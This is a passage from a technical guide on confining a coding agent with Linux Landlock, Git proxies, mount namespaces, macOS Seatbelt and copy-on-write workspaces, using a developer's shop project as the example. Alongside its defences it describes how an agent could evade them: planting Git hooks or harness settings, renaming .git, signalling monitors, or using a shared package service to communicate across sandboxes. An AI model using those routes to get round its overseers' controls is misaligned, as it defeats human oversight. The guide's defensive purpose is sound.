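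Ana can often rewrite a rule about a command as a rule about its effect, as in her rule for `.git/hooks`. For example, "Do not run `rm` on the product photos" becomes "no process started by the agent may delete files below `/home/ana/shop/images`".

"Never push to `main`" is harder to enforce, because a forbidden push and a permitted one both use a connection to the same server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes running a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, outside the sandbox. The Git client inside the sandbox has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks the Git traffic, including whether the push goes to the configured branch, and only then adds the token that the code-hosting service accepts. If the agent wrote its own Git client, it would still lack that token.

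Some rules have no good equivalent. One ActPlane rule kills a `git commit` unless `go test` has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. The kernel can check the order of events and whether the test command reported success. But the rule identifies both programs by name, and a successful run doesn't show that the tests cover the change. Ana can use a rule like this to remind the agent to run the tests and to block some untested commits, but she shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

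### Sorting the shop's rules

Ana can sort her rules with the following procedure:

1. Rewrite the rule as an effect on a file, a connection or another resource. If it has no such effect, put it in the instruction file.
2. If she can specify the resource and the forbidden operation before the session, give the rule to the kernel.
3. If the decision depends on a run-time value, such as a host or a Git branch, give it to a supervisor or proxy that the agent cannot change.
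4. If the decision depends on file contents, the purpose of the action or her approval, use an application-level check. Then add a kernel rule that limits the damage if the check fails.
5. If no layer can decide reliably, deny the action.

Applied to the shop, this gives:

| Rule | Layer | Reason | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No writes in `/home/ana` outside the shop | Kernel | Ana can list the writable directories in advance | Build tools may need exceptions for their caches |
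| No writes to `.agent/` | Kernel | The path stays the same | The harness needs the same rule if it edits files from outside the sandbox |
| No writes to `.git/hooks` | Kernel | The path stays the same | Other project files may contain code that Ana runs later |
| No reading of Ana's private keys | Kernel | The agent's task does not require them | Copies may exist in other places |
| Connections only to the package registry | Supervisor or proxy | The destination appears at run time | The registry may relay data elsewhere |
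| No pushes to `main` | Proxy | The branch appears in the Git traffic | A second credential inside the sandbox would defeat the rule |
| Ask before any push | Application | Only Ana can approve it | A script can push without a matching tool call, though the proxy still protects `main` |
| No new dependencies without approval | Kernel, with an exception for approved tasks | The list of dependencies is a known file | The exception permits any change to that file |
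| Run the tests before committing | Application, or a kernel rule that tracks earlier events | The decision depends on the order of events | The rule relies on command names |
| Prefer `const` to `let` | Application, using a linter | The decision depends on file contents | A linter that checks only tool calls misses edits by scripts |
| Explain each change first | Instruction file | The rule concerns only the model's text | The model may ignore it |

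The gap in the `.agent/` row exists in Claude Code. Its sandbox covers shell commands, while the harness's own file tools follow the permission rules. A sandbox setting that forbids reading a file therefore does not stop the harness's reading tool. However, Claude Code uses its permission rules for edits when it builds the sandbox configuration, so Ana can write an edit rule once, as a permission rule, and both layers will apply it.

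The best solution for the private keys is to keep them out of the sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's argument that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever causes the attempt. The proxy holds the Git token for the same reason, and the agent can use the token through the proxy without having a copy.

The registry rule has failed in practice. In the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal evaluations, agents had restricted network access but could use a shared service for downloading packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this service could make outbound requests for the agents, and agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used it to communicate. If Ana allows a service, she has to consider what it can do for the agent as well as what the agent can do directly.

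### Rules for a single task

A few rules, such as whether the agent may change the dependencies, depend on what Ana wants today. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes deriving such restrictions for each tool call. An application-level component uses the agent's identity, the origin of its input and the tool's declared needs to produce a list of permitted system calls. The kernel applies the list to the tool and all its descendants. It can enforce the list exactly, but if the application-level component allows too much, the kernel allows it as well.

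No one has a reliable method for turning natural language into a correct policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem and notes that existing systems usually leave the translation to a language model without verifying the result.

Zheng and colleagues tested unverified translation on 361 workplace tasks that each call for an unsafe action. Before each task, an agent wrote ActPlane rules from the task description alone. Without rules, the agent under test behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these cases. Its rules also fired in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without them. The result is encouraging, but the descriptions called for the unsafe action, which gave the rule writer a good indication of what to forbid. With a prompt injection, the dangerous instruction appears only after the rules are in place.

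Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, leave the decision to a person. The user keeps a list of assets, such as files and directories. For each task, every asset on the list receives one of three values:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks file operations on the asset.
- `no_egress` permits local use, but a process that reads the asset loses network access.

A model may suggest the values, but the person confirms each one. A privileged program then checks this contract and loads it into the kernel while the task waits. If any step fails, the task does not start.

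The `no_egress` value lets an agent read a file but not send its contents off the machine, a restriction that ordinary file and network rules cannot express. For example, an agent may need to read a file of customer orders to summarise it, and need the network at other times. Under `no_egress`, the kernel marks any process that reads the file. If that process writes to another file or a pipe, the kernel marks that too, along with any process that reads from it. A marked process can neither open an external connection nor send data over one that was already open.

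Marks accumulate and an ordinary task cannot remove them, which is safe but can restrict too much. A harness normally reads a command's output through a pipe, so under the paper's rules a harness inside the restricted task would also acquire the mark and lose its connection to a model on a remote server. Cui and colleagues leave realistic agent workloads to future work, so it is unclear how well the design would suit Ana's agent.

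ContractWarden passed all 19 security tests in each of 30 runs, 570 runs in total. ActPlane fully passed 9 of the 19 in one run of each. In one of the failures, it blocked the creation of a file but left an empty one behind. However, the tests follow ContractWarden's goals and do not cover much of what ActPlane can express, so they don't show which system is better overall. On workloads that did little except access files, ContractWarden added about 12–13% to the running time in a virtual machine and 36–62% on a physical one. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model should slow down much less.

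ContractWarden is a poor fit for the core of Ana's rule. It has no setting for "may read but not write", which she wants for `.git/hooks`, and it does not protect assets missing from the list. Landlock can refuse writes everywhere except in the directories she names. Cui and colleagues themselves suggest using Landlock or a container for the general limits, a contract for assets whose treatment depends on the task, and the agent's own software for explanations.

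With a contract, Ana makes a few decisions about named files before the work begins, instead of judging hundreds of commands during it as she would with permission prompts. This should be easier to do well, but Cui and colleagues have not tested it with users, and the kernel will strictly enforce her choices even if they are careless.

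## Applying a restriction to a process and all its descendants

With Landlock, the kernel enforces Ana's write rules on one process and its descendants. The launcher, the small trusted program that starts the agent, determines which process that is. The rules can't cover everything that runs as `ana`, because then Ana couldn't change `.git/hooks` in her own editor.

### The launch sequence

Linux starts a new program in two stages. A process first copies itself with the system call `fork` or `clone`. The copy then calls `execve`, which replaces its program with another one. Between the two calls the copy still runs the launcher's code, which gives the launcher a chance to restrict it:

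1. *Prepare the rules.* The launcher creates a ruleset, a list of the actions that Landlock will permit on files and other resources. This has no effect on any process yet.
2. *Start a child process.* The launcher calls `fork`.
3. *Set `no_new_privs`.* The child sets this flag on itself so that it can't gain extra rights by starting another program.
4. *Apply the restriction.* The child passes the ruleset to the kernel with `landlock_restrict_self`.
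5. *Run the agent or its command.* The child calls `execve`. The new program runs in the same process, with the flag and the rules still in force.

The launcher uses a child process because no process can lift its own Landlock restriction. If the launcher restricted itself, it could not start a later session with wider rules. A launcher that has nothing to do after starting the agent can skip step 2, restrict itself and then replace itself with the agent.

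If step 5 came before step 4, the agent's program would start with all of Ana's rights and would have to restrict itself. Any process it started before doing so would stay unrestricted, because a new process inherits only the rules its parent has at that moment. Step 3 has to come before step 4 because the kernel otherwise rejects a ruleset from a process without administrative rights. Since version 11 of Landlock's interface (ABI 11), a single call can do steps 3 and 4, and it sets the flag only if the restriction succeeds.

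The launcher must stop if either step fails. Otherwise, step 5 would start an unrestricted agent and Ana might not notice. Salaün advises application developers to apply whatever the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. This suits an image viewer that restricts itself in case it has a bug, since partial protection is better than none. But Ana is relying on the restriction, so her launcher should fail closed. The sandbox in *Sandlock* does so: it checks the version at startup and refuses to run below ABI 6, which requires Linux 6.12 or later. Its child process also waits before step 5 until the supervisor is ready to handle system calls, so none of the untrusted program's code runs unsupervised.

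Landlock checks for write access when a process opens a file, so its rules do not cover files opened before step 4. Open files normally stay open across both `fork` and `execve`, so if the launcher had its own settings file open for writing, the agent would inherit the ability to write to it. The launcher should close such files or mark them to close automatically at step 5.

### What `no_new_privs` prevents

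Some programs gain rights when they start. `sudo`, for example, belongs to root, the administrator's account, and is marked setuid, so the kernel runs it as root no matter who starts it. Other programs gain a group's rights or individual administrative powers, which Linux calls capabilities. If a process has the `no_new_privs` flag set, any such program it starts runs without the extra rights. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, every descendant inherits the flag and no process can unset it.

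Landlock requires the `no_new_privs` flag to protect privileged programs from their callers. Without this requirement, any user could start a setuid program under rules that its developers never expected. A program running as root that couldn't read its configuration might, for instance, fall back on unsafe defaults. Linux man-pages' *landlock_restrict_self(2)* gives this protection as the reason for the requirement in both Landlock and seccomp. The flag isn't needed to stop an agent from escaping its restriction with `sudo`, because Landlock also restricts processes that run as root.

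The flag still helps Ana because a process with root privileges could do many things that her file rules don't cover. But it also prevents her agent from installing system packages with `sudo`, so she has to install them before the session.

Because the flag covers only `execve`, an agent that starts as root keeps root's rights. A process can also create a user namespace, an isolated environment in which it holds every capability. Those capabilities work only inside the namespace, but they let the process reach more of the kernel's code, where a flaw might help it escape. Salaün describes rules for capabilities and namespaces that became available with ABI 12.

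The `no_new_privs` flag can also interfere with an administrator's own policy. Some policies switch to stricter rules when a particular program starts, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that this switch may not happen when the flag is set. An administrator who already confines programs with SELinux or AppArmor should test those policies with the flag set.

### Inheritance and layers

The rules in force on a process make up its Landlock domain. The kernel stores the domain with the process's credentials, which also record its user account, and each new process inherits both. The rules therefore apply to every descendant, however deep in the process tree it is and whatever language its program uses. They also remain in force after the parent exits, so if a test starts a web server in the background, the server stays restricted for as long as it runs, even after the test ends.

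A restricted process can apply a further ruleset to itself, which the kernel adds to the domain as a new layer. An action then needs permission from every layer. Suppose Ana's launcher permits writes only in `/home/ana/shop`, and a test tool then restricts its own writes to `/home/ana/shop/tmp`. The tool and its children can write only in `tmp`. If the tool's ruleset instead permitted writes anywhere in `/home/ana`, they would still be limited to `/home/ana/shop` by Ana's layer. The launcher's restrictions therefore hold even if the programs that add layers are untrusted.

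At most 16 layers can stack, according to Salaün's kernel documentation from October 2026. The Linux manual page gives the limit as 64, but a developer should plan for the lower number. A process that tries to add a seventeenth layer gets an error and must either stop or run without the extra protection, though Ana's rules stay in force. The shop needs perhaps three layers, one each from the launcher, the harness and a tool that restricts itself. A harness that added a layer for every step of a long session could run out, so it should build one complete ruleset for each process it starts.

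### Threads that started earlier

A process can contain several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Landlock applies a restriction to the thread that requests it and to any threads or processes that thread later starts. Other threads that were already running keep their old rights.

The launch sequence avoids this problem because `fork` copies only the calling thread, so the child has only one thread when it restricts itself. A harness that restricts itself after startup is more likely to have the problem because it may already have started other threads. An unrestricted thread could still write to `.git/hooks`, and the restricted thread could influence it through their shared memory, so the process as a whole would be only as restricted as its least restricted thread.

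Landlock ABI 8 added the `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC` flag, which makes the kernel apply the new configuration to all threads of the process at once. If the calling thread has `no_new_privs` set, the kernel sets it on the other threads too. On an older kernel, the program has to restrict itself before it starts a second thread.

The flag replaces whatever Landlock configuration the other threads had. If one thread had restricted itself more tightly than the caller, it would lose those extra limits. This doesn't weaken the rules from Ana's launcher, because every thread in the harness, including the caller, inherited them. But it means a developer should not rely on per-thread restrictions to keep two agents apart inside one process.

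### Influence over unrestricted processes

Ana's editor runs as `ana` but outside the agent's process tree. If the agent could take control of the editor, it could write to `.git/hooks` through the editor. Landlock limits several ways a restricted process can influence an unrestricted one.

Debuggers use the system call `ptrace` to read and change another process's memory. The ordinary check often allows this between two processes of the same user. Landlock lets a restricted process debug only processes in its own domain or in a domain nested inside it, all of which have at least the same restrictions. The agent can therefore debug its own tests but not Ana's editor or the launcher. This limit applies automatically to every restricted process and also protects sensitive entries in `/proc`, the directory where Linux exposes information about running processes.

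The launcher has to request the next two limits, which require ABI 6 or later:

- *Signals* are short notifications between processes, including the one that kills a process. The agent can then send them only to processes in its own domain or a nested one, so it can't kill a monitoring program that Ana runs beside it.
- *Abstract sockets* are endpoints for communication between local processes. They have names but no files, so file rules don't cover them. The agent can then connect only to abstract sockets that a process in its own domain or a nested one created.

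Neither limit allows exceptions. If the shop's tests use an abstract socket belonging to a database that Ana started herself, she has to start the database inside the restricted session or leave that limit off. Since ABI 9, Landlock can also restrict connections to local sockets that have a path in the file system, and for these a rule can permit a particular path.

These measures restrict the agent's outgoing requests, but an unrestricted process can still contact the agent or hand it a file already opened for writing. The agent can also keep using a socket that it connected before the restriction. Background services outside the agent's process tree may act on its requests in other ways, which the restriction doesn't prevent.

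### Restricting the whole agent or each command

Ana can have the harness restrict each command it starts, or she can restrict the harness itself. The trees below show the shop's processes in each case. A harness hook is a command the harness runs at certain points, such as after an edit, and is separate from the Git hooks in Ana's rule.

```
EACH COMMAND

Ana's session                        free
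├── editor                           free
└── harness, with its file tools     free
    ├── harness hook                 free
    ├── MCP server                   free
    └── shell running "npm test"     BOUND
        └── test runner              BOUND
            └── helper script        BOUND

THE WHOLE AGENT

Ana's session                        free
├── editor                           free
└── launcher                         free
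    └── harness, with its file tools BOUND
        ├── harness hook             BOUND
        ├── MCP server               BOUND
        └── shell running "npm test" BOUND
            └── test runner          BOUND
                └── helper script    BOUND
```

With per-command restriction, no script that `npm test` starts, directly or indirectly, can write to `.git/hooks`. The harness's editing tool still can, unless a permission rule stops it. Anthropic lists other components that run outside Claude Code's command sandbox with the user's full access: hooks, local MCP servers, plugin monitors, the language servers that analyse code, and helpers such as the command that fills the status line.

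These programs can cause trouble even if they are not malicious. Suppose a harness hook runs the project's code formatter after every edit, and the formatter loads a configuration file that can contain code. The agent is allowed to edit that file because it is part of the project. Any code the agent adds to it would run with all of Ana's rights, even though the agent never ran an unrestricted command.

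Products differ in which processes they sandbox. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox covers spawned commands as well as the built-in file operations. Zed, a code editor with its own agent, sandboxes that agent's tool calls but not the editor, its extensions, language servers or agents from other companies. Ana should therefore check which processes a product's sandbox restricts before she relies on it.

The main advantage of per-command restriction is that each command can have different rules. *Sandlock* goes further and applies separate rules to each stage of a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each passes its output to the next. One stage might read customer data without network access, while the next has network access but receives only what the first passes on. This protects against planted instructions better than one set of rules for the whole pipeline. *Sandlock* assumes that the agent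 software embedding it is trustworthy, so it would not help if that software were compromised.

Restricting the whole agent also stops the harness's file tools, hooks and MCP servers from writing to `.git/hooks`. A command retried outside the harness's own sandbox still inherits the launcher's restriction, so the agent can't gain write access by getting the harness to skip its own safeguards.

But the rules then have to be loose enough for the harness to work. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the sandbox runtime, a tool that can restrict all of Claude Code. The harness needs to connect to the model provider and write to the project, a temporary directory and its own configuration in the user's home directory. Every command the agent runs inherits the same access, so a test script could again plant a hook for a later session that Ana starts without the runtime. Anthropic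 therefore advises users to deny writes to the paths from which Claude Code loads hooks and permission rules.

For the shop, this means the harness can't write to `.agent/` either. If Ana tells it not to ask again about a command, it can't save her answer there, so she has to edit the settings herself from outside the session.

NVIDIA goes further than the second tree. It recommends, though it doesn't make this mandatory, sandboxing the entire development environment and everything it starts, such as hooks, tool calls and the scripts that launch MCP servers. This matters most when the harness is an editor extension, because restricting only the agent's commands would leave the extension unrestricted. Restricting the editor's process from the start covers both. Ana would then need a second, unrestricted editor to change `.git/hooks` herself, since the kernel can't distinguish her saves from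 the extension's in the restricted editor.

For short sessions that Ana supervises, it may be enough to restrict each command and set matching permission rules for the file tools. If she leaves the agent to work alone, she should restrict the whole agent. Anthropic likewise considers its command sandbox not enough on its own for fully unattended work.

The two can also be combined, with wide rules around the harness and narrower ones around each command. This is easy if both use Landlock, because Landlock restrictions can be layered. Other combinations can conflict. Claude Code's command sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, which mounts file systems to control which files a command can reach. A process under Landlock's file restrictions can't mount file systems, so the sandbox would probably fail there. Anthropic suggests a container or virtual machine as the outer boundary, though the inner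 sandbox needs a weaker setting in a container without administrative rights.

### Narrower rules for a sub-agent

Some harnesses let an agent start sub-agents, which each handle part of a task. Suppose Ana's agent gives a sub-agent the job of compressing the product photos. The sub-agent needs to write only to `/home/ana/shop/images`. If it runs as a separate process, the harness can start it through the same launch sequence with one more Landlock layer. The main agent could still debug or signal the sub-agent, but the sub-agent could do neither to the main agent if the new layer also limits signals.

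ActPlane has a more flexible version of this, which Zheng and colleagues call policy domains. Each domain covers a process tree and has a parent domain. The rules that apply in a domain *D* are

policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

where local(*D*) contains the rules added for *D* itself. If Ana forbids writes to `.git/hooks` and the main agent forbids its sub-agent to delete photos, both rules bind the sub-agent. The second has no effect on the main agent or on its other sub-agents.

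In ActPlane, a checker inside the kernel examines the rules that an agent adds while it runs. The checker has to prevent the agent from bypassing inherited rules as well as deleting them. For example, an inherited rule might block commits unless the tests have passed, with ActPlane using a label to record a pass. An agent could bypass this rule by defining a new way to get that label, so the checker rejects such definitions. Unlike Landlock, ActPlane requires administrative rights to load.

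Labels accumulate over a long session and can end up blocking too much. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels, but this is hard to reconcile with their rule that a new process inherits its parent's labels. Before relying on a restriction that depends on what a process has already read or run, Ana should test that a new subprocess can't escape it.

Both Landlock and ActPlane also need the kernel's records to distinguish the sub-agent from its parent. If the harness runs all its agents inside one process, the kernel cannot apply different rules to their file edits. The harness could still restrict each sub-agent's commands, but edits made through the harness's own file tools would have the main agent's wider access. A developer who wants a firm boundary between agents should run each one in a separate process.

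## Denying writes to files and directories

Ana's launcher can restrict the right processes, but it still needs a ruleset. Landlock can enforce her ban on writes outside the workspace with a few rules. The paths `.agent/` and `.git/hooks` are harder to protect, because Landlock cannot allow writes to a directory while denying them in one part of it.

### The operations that count as writing

An agent can destroy a file without opening it for writing, for example by deleting it or renaming another file over it. A ban on writing therefore has to cover several operations. Landlock has these rights for them (in program code, each name starts with `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_`):

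| Operation | Landlock right | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file to change its contents | `WRITE_FILE` | ABI 1 |
| Shorten or empty a file (truncate it) | `TRUNCATE` | ABI 3; always allowed before |
| Create something | `MAKE_REG` for an ordinary file, `MAKE_DIR` for a directory, `MAKE_SYM` for a symbolic link, and others for sockets, pipes and devices | ABI 1 |
| Delete a file or an empty directory | `REMOVE_FILE`, `REMOVE_DIR` | ABI 1 |
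| Rename within one directory | The right to remove and the right to make that type of file | ABI 1 |
| Move or hard-link to another directory | `REFER` on both directories, the right to make the file in the new one and, for a move, the right to remove it from the old one | ABI 2; always refused before |

A hard link is a second name for an existing file. Both names lead to the same contents, so a change made through one name also appears under the other.

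Before ABI 2, Landlock blocked every move or link between directories, which was safe but broke some programs. Before ABI 3, it could not block truncation, so an agent with no write access to Ana's shell startup file could still empty it. Ana's launcher should therefore not start the agent on a kernel without ABI 3, which came with Linux 6.2.

The `TRUNCATE` and `WRITE_FILE` rights overlap in ways that are easy to get wrong. A process can empty a file without `WRITE_FILE`, but it often needs both rights to save a new version over an old one. On some file systems, a process can shorten a file it has open for writing even without `TRUNCATE`. Salaün strongly recommends granting both rights or neither.

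Each ruleset also has to list the rights it handles. Landlock denies the listed rights wherever no rule grants them and leaves the others unrestricted, except for `REFER`, which every ruleset denies by default. If Ana's launcher did not list `REMOVE_FILE`, the agent could delete any file that `ana` can delete, and Ana would get no error message.

Landlock has no right for changing a file's permissions, timestamps or extended attributes, so it cannot stop a process from doing so, even outside the workspace. The agent can't gain write access by changing permissions, because Landlock's check applies in addition to them. But the agent could make one of Ana's private files readable to other accounts.

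### How Landlock decides

A Landlock rule grants rights on a file, or on a directory and what lies below it. When a process requests access, the kernel starts at the file and walks up through the directories above it, checking for rules on the way. A layer grants a right if at least one rule on this path grants it. The access succeeds only if every layer grants it and the other access controls, such as file permissions, also allow it. For a file *f* and a right *r* that all the layers handle, Landlock's part of this is:

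allowed(*f*, *r*) = for every layer, some rule on *f* or a directory above it grants *r*

Suppose Ana's launcher handles every right in the table and adds three rules:

1. All of these rights below `/home/ana/shop`.
2. All of these rights below a temporary directory created for the agent.
3. `WRITE_FILE` and `TRUNCATE` on `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever programs write to it.

Many build tools need the last two rules. *Sandlock* reports tests in which Python, make, Node and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to such scratch locations. A separate temporary directory is safer than the shared `/tmp`, where Ana's other programs may keep files. The ruleset does not handle reading or executing, so it leaves both unrestricted.

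The kernel would decide these requests as follows:

| Attempt | Rights needed | Rule found on the path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.js` | `WRITE_FILE` | `/home/ana/shop` | Allowed |
| Create `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt` | `MAKE_REG`, `WRITE_FILE` | `/home/ana/shop` | Allowed |
| Move `notes.txt` to `/home/ana/shop/docs` | `REFER` on both directories, `REMOVE_FILE` in the old one, `MAKE_REG` in the new one | `/home/ana/shop` | Allowed |
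| Add a line to `/home/ana/.bashrc`, Ana's shell startup file | `WRITE_FILE` | None | Refused |
| Hard-link `.bashrc` into the workspace | `REFER` on both directories, `MAKE_REG` in the workspace | None for `/home/ana` | Refused |
| Rename `/home/ana/shop` itself | `REMOVE_DIR` and `MAKE_DIR` in `/home/ana` | None | Refused |
| Change `cart.js` from a test tool that has restricted itself to `/home/ana/shop/tmp` | `WRITE_FILE` | `/home/ana/shop` in the launcher's layer, none in the tool's | Refused |
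| Empty `/home/ana/shop/.agent/settings.json` | `TRUNCATE` | `/home/ana/shop` | Allowed, against Ana's rule |
| Create a file in `/home/ana/shop/.git/hooks` | `MAKE_REG`, `WRITE_FILE` | `/home/ana/shop` | Allowed, against Ana's rule |

The hard link would be dangerous if Landlock allowed it, because it would give `.bashrc` a second path, inside the workspace, where Ana's rule allows writing. Even if both directories had `REFER`, Landlock would refuse a move or link that gave the file more rights than it had before. In that case, it returns the error that the kernel normally uses for moves between file systems. Programs such as `mv` usually respond by copying the file, which leaves the original's contents unchanged.

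The agent can't use a symbolic link in the workspace to write to `.bashrc`, because the kernel follows the link and applies the rules for the target file. The agent also can't rename the workspace, because the rights to create and remove apply only to a directory's contents.

### Why Landlock cannot make an exception

An extra rule that grants only reading on `.git/hooks` would not protect it from writes, because the kernel would still find the write rights Ana granted on `/home/ana/shop` further up the path. A developer trying to restrict `rpmbuild`, a tool that builds software packages, ran into the same problem. Salaün (2024) confirmed in a reply on a kernel mailing list that the rights granted by rules in one ruleset add up, wherever the rules sit in the file tree. Only a nested ruleset, which forms another layer, can take rights away.

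Adding more layers does not help Ana either, because a right that a layer grants on a directory also applies to everything below it. Several layers together allow a write only if all of them grant it. If they all let an agent create files in `/home/ana/shop`, they all let it create files in `/home/ana/shop/.git/hooks` too.

Ana could drop the rule for the workspace and list its parts instead, such as `src`, `tests`, `docs` and the file `package.json`. The agent still couldn't write to the protected paths, but it could no longer create, delete or rename anything at the top level of the project. Even an edit to `package.json` might fail, although the agent is allowed to change its contents, because many programs save a file by writing a new one beside it and renaming it over the old one. Ana would also have to update the list whenever she added a directory.

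Git creates temporary lock files directly in `.git` when it commits, so the agent needs the right to create files there in order to commit. Landlock also applies that right to `.git/hooks`. With Landlock alone, Ana has to choose between letting the agent commit and protecting her hooks.

A proposed change to the kernel would solve this. Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, describes a flag that stops a file or directory from inheriting the rights granted above it. One example is a sandbox that can write to a user's home directory but not to `.bashrc`. The proposal reached its ninth version in June 2026. The October 2026 kernel documentation does not include the flag, and the only flag it lists for adding a rule concerns logging.

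Exceptions are difficult partly because a file can have more than one parent directory. Wang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 1/5] landlock*, a review of an earlier version, raised this problem for hard links and bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear in a second place. If that directory is inside a forbidden one, a path through the bind mount bypasses the forbidden directory, so the exception doesn't apply.

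### Read-only mounts

On Linux, Ana can protect paths inside the workspace by mounting them read-only. A mount attaches a tree of files at a directory, and a bind mount can attach a directory on top of itself as read-only. Linux can also give a process and its descendants their own set of mounts, called a mount namespace. If Ana runs the agent in its own namespace and mounts `.git/hooks` read-only there, the agent can't write to that directory, but her editor, which runs outside the namespace, still can.

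In the child process, before applying Landlock, the launcher does the following:

1. *Create missing paths.* If `.agent` or `.git/hooks` does not exist, it creates an empty directory.
2. *Separate the mounts.* It enters a new user namespace, which lets it mount without administrative rights, and a new mount namespace.
3. *Fix the parent in place.* It binds `.git` onto itself and leaves it writable.
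4. *Cover the protected paths.* It binds `.agent` and `.git/hooks` onto themselves, read-only.
5. *Re-enter the workspace.* It changes into `/home/ana/shop` again, so that relative paths go through the new mounts.

The launcher then applies Landlock and starts the agent. It has to set up the mounts first because a process under Landlock's file restrictions cannot change mounts, which also prevents the agent from removing them later. If the agent tries to write to a hook, Landlock allows the write, but the kernel refuses it because the mount is read-only. A read-only mount also blocks changes to permissions and timestamps, which Landlock does not block.

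An earlier version of Codex worked in much the same way. According to *linux sandbox*, a page from its source code repository, Codex bound `.git` and its own settings read-only before applying Landlock. Newer versions set up the mounts with bubblewrap and give priority to the more specific path, which allows exceptions within exceptions. The later *linux sandbox* page gives the example of a writable `/repo`, an inaccessible `/repo/a` and a writable `/repo/a/b`. Landlock can't do this because its rules only add rights.

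**Paths that do not exist yet.** A mount needs an existing file or directory to cover. If the project had no `.agent/` and the launcher skipped step 1, the agent could create the directory and fill it with settings for the next session. The *linux sandbox* page says that Codex instead mounts `/dev/null` on the first missing part of the path, so the agent can't create anything there. Both solutions put something where programs might expect nothing, and some may not handle that.

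OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex users, however, lists `.agents` and `.codex` as protected only when they exist as directories. Because the two descriptions differ, anyone relying on this protection should test it in a project without those directories.

Step 3 prevents the agent from renaming `.git` and putting a new directory in its place, which it could otherwise do because it can write to the workspace. The original hooks would remain unchanged in the renamed directory, but Ana's next commit would use the replacement. Linux doesn't allow a mount point to be renamed or deleted from within the same namespace, so binding `.git` onto itself keeps it in place while leaving it writable. `.agent` can't be renamed either, because it is also a mount point, and Landlock prevents the agent from renaming the workspace.

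Suess warns that a process could also use this kind of rename to move a protected directory before the session ends, causing the next session to apply its rules to the wrong place. Landlock attaches its rules to inodes, the kernel's records of files, which don't change when a file is renamed. A rename therefore can't remove a rule during the session, but the launcher looks up the path again when the next session starts. The proposed flag would block renames of the protected directory and every directory above it.

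Even the flag would not help if something moved the directories while the launcher was preparing its rules. Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v9 6/9] landlock*, places such changes outside Landlock's threat model. The same risk applies to Ana's mounts, because a web server left running by an earlier session can still write to the workspace. She should stop any such processes before starting a new session.

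Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, rather than only the hooks. This avoids the problem of a renamed parent directory, but the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. In some projects `.git` is a file that points to a repository elsewhere, and Codex then protects both the file and the directory it points to.

Ana's narrower rule allows commits but leaves `.git/config` writable. A setting in this file can make Git load hooks from a different directory, so she should protect it too. Some Git commands will then fail, such as those that record which remote branch a local branch follows.

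A mount on a single file is also lost when the file is replaced, which is how Git changes its configuration. If Ana changes Git's configuration from outside a running session, the new file is unprotected. She should therefore change protected files only between sessions.

### Deny rules on macOS

Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, has both allow and deny rules, so Ana could allow writes in the workspace and then deny them in `.agent` and `.git/hooks`, without any mounts. In Claude Code, which uses Seatbelt on macOS, she would list the denied paths in the `denyWrite` setting.

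Seatbelt matches a file's path, so a rule for `.agent` applies even if someone creates the directory after the session starts. But if the agent renames `.git`, the hooks inside it move to a path that their rule doesn't cover. The profile therefore also has to deny renaming or deleting `.git` and any other directory between the workspace and a protected path.

### Settings outside the workspace

Ana can avoid some exceptions by moving protected files out of the workspace. If the agent's settings are in `/home/ana/.config/agent`, her Landlock rules already prevent the agent from changing them, creating the directory if it is missing, or renaming the directories above it. This fits Salaün's advice to give separate directories their own rights where possible, instead of relying on rights from a common parent.

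Git can load hooks from outside the project too. But the repository's own configuration can override that choice, so `.git/config` would still need protection.

Moving the settings only works if the harness doesn't trust settings in the project. If the harness still reads `.agent/` from the project, the agent can create a new one. Claude Code does read project settings but ignores some of them. According to Anthropic, a project's settings cannot turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. Since version 2.1.285, they also can't re-enable retries outside the sandbox if a user has disabled them in their own settings.

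These limits are application-level checks, and the harness's developers have to get them right for each setting. If a harness reads any settings from the project, Ana should make the location of those settings read-only, even if her main settings are elsewhere.

### A copy-on-write workspace

The methods described so far block forbidden writes. A copy-on-write workspace instead lets the agent write to what appears to be the project but stores the changes separately, so Ana can review them before they reach the real files.

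Sandlock does this by default. Its supervisor intercepts the system calls that open, create, delete, rename or list files, and redirects writes to a separate directory. A sandboxed process that reads a file gets the changed version if there is one and the original otherwise, and directory listings combine the two. If the agent edits `cart.js` and then runs the tests, the tests use the new version, while Ana's editor still opens the old one.

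Sandlock can also use BranchFS, a file system that captures the writes itself, so that file operations don't have to go through the supervisor. BranchFS can also limit how much space the changes take up. Neither version needs administrative rights or a mount namespace. When the session ends, Sandlock can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry run shows what would change without changing anything. *Sandlock* cites an earlier sandbox, MBOX from 2013, which also captured a program's writes and let the user commit them afterwards.

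This approach needs no special preparation for a protected path that does not exist yet or a parent directory that is renamed. If the agent creates `.agent/` or replaces `.git`, the change appears with its other changes and does not affect the real project until Ana accepts it.

A single `npm install` can change thousands of files, so Ana could easily miss a new hook when reviewing the changes. The program that commits the changes should therefore automatically reject any that affect a protected path, including a rename of a directory above it.

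Ana also can't work on the same files as easily during the session, because she and the agent have different versions. Sandlock captures changes to files but not network requests, so discarding the changes does not undo a message that the agent has already sent.

| Method | Protected path that doesn't exist yet | Renamed parent directory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mounts | The launcher has to create or block it | The launcher has to make the parent a mount point | Needs namespaces, which some systems restrict |
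| Seatbelt deny rules | Covered | The profile has to deny the rename | Only available on macOS |
| Settings outside the workspace | Covered | Covered | The harness must not trust settings in the project |
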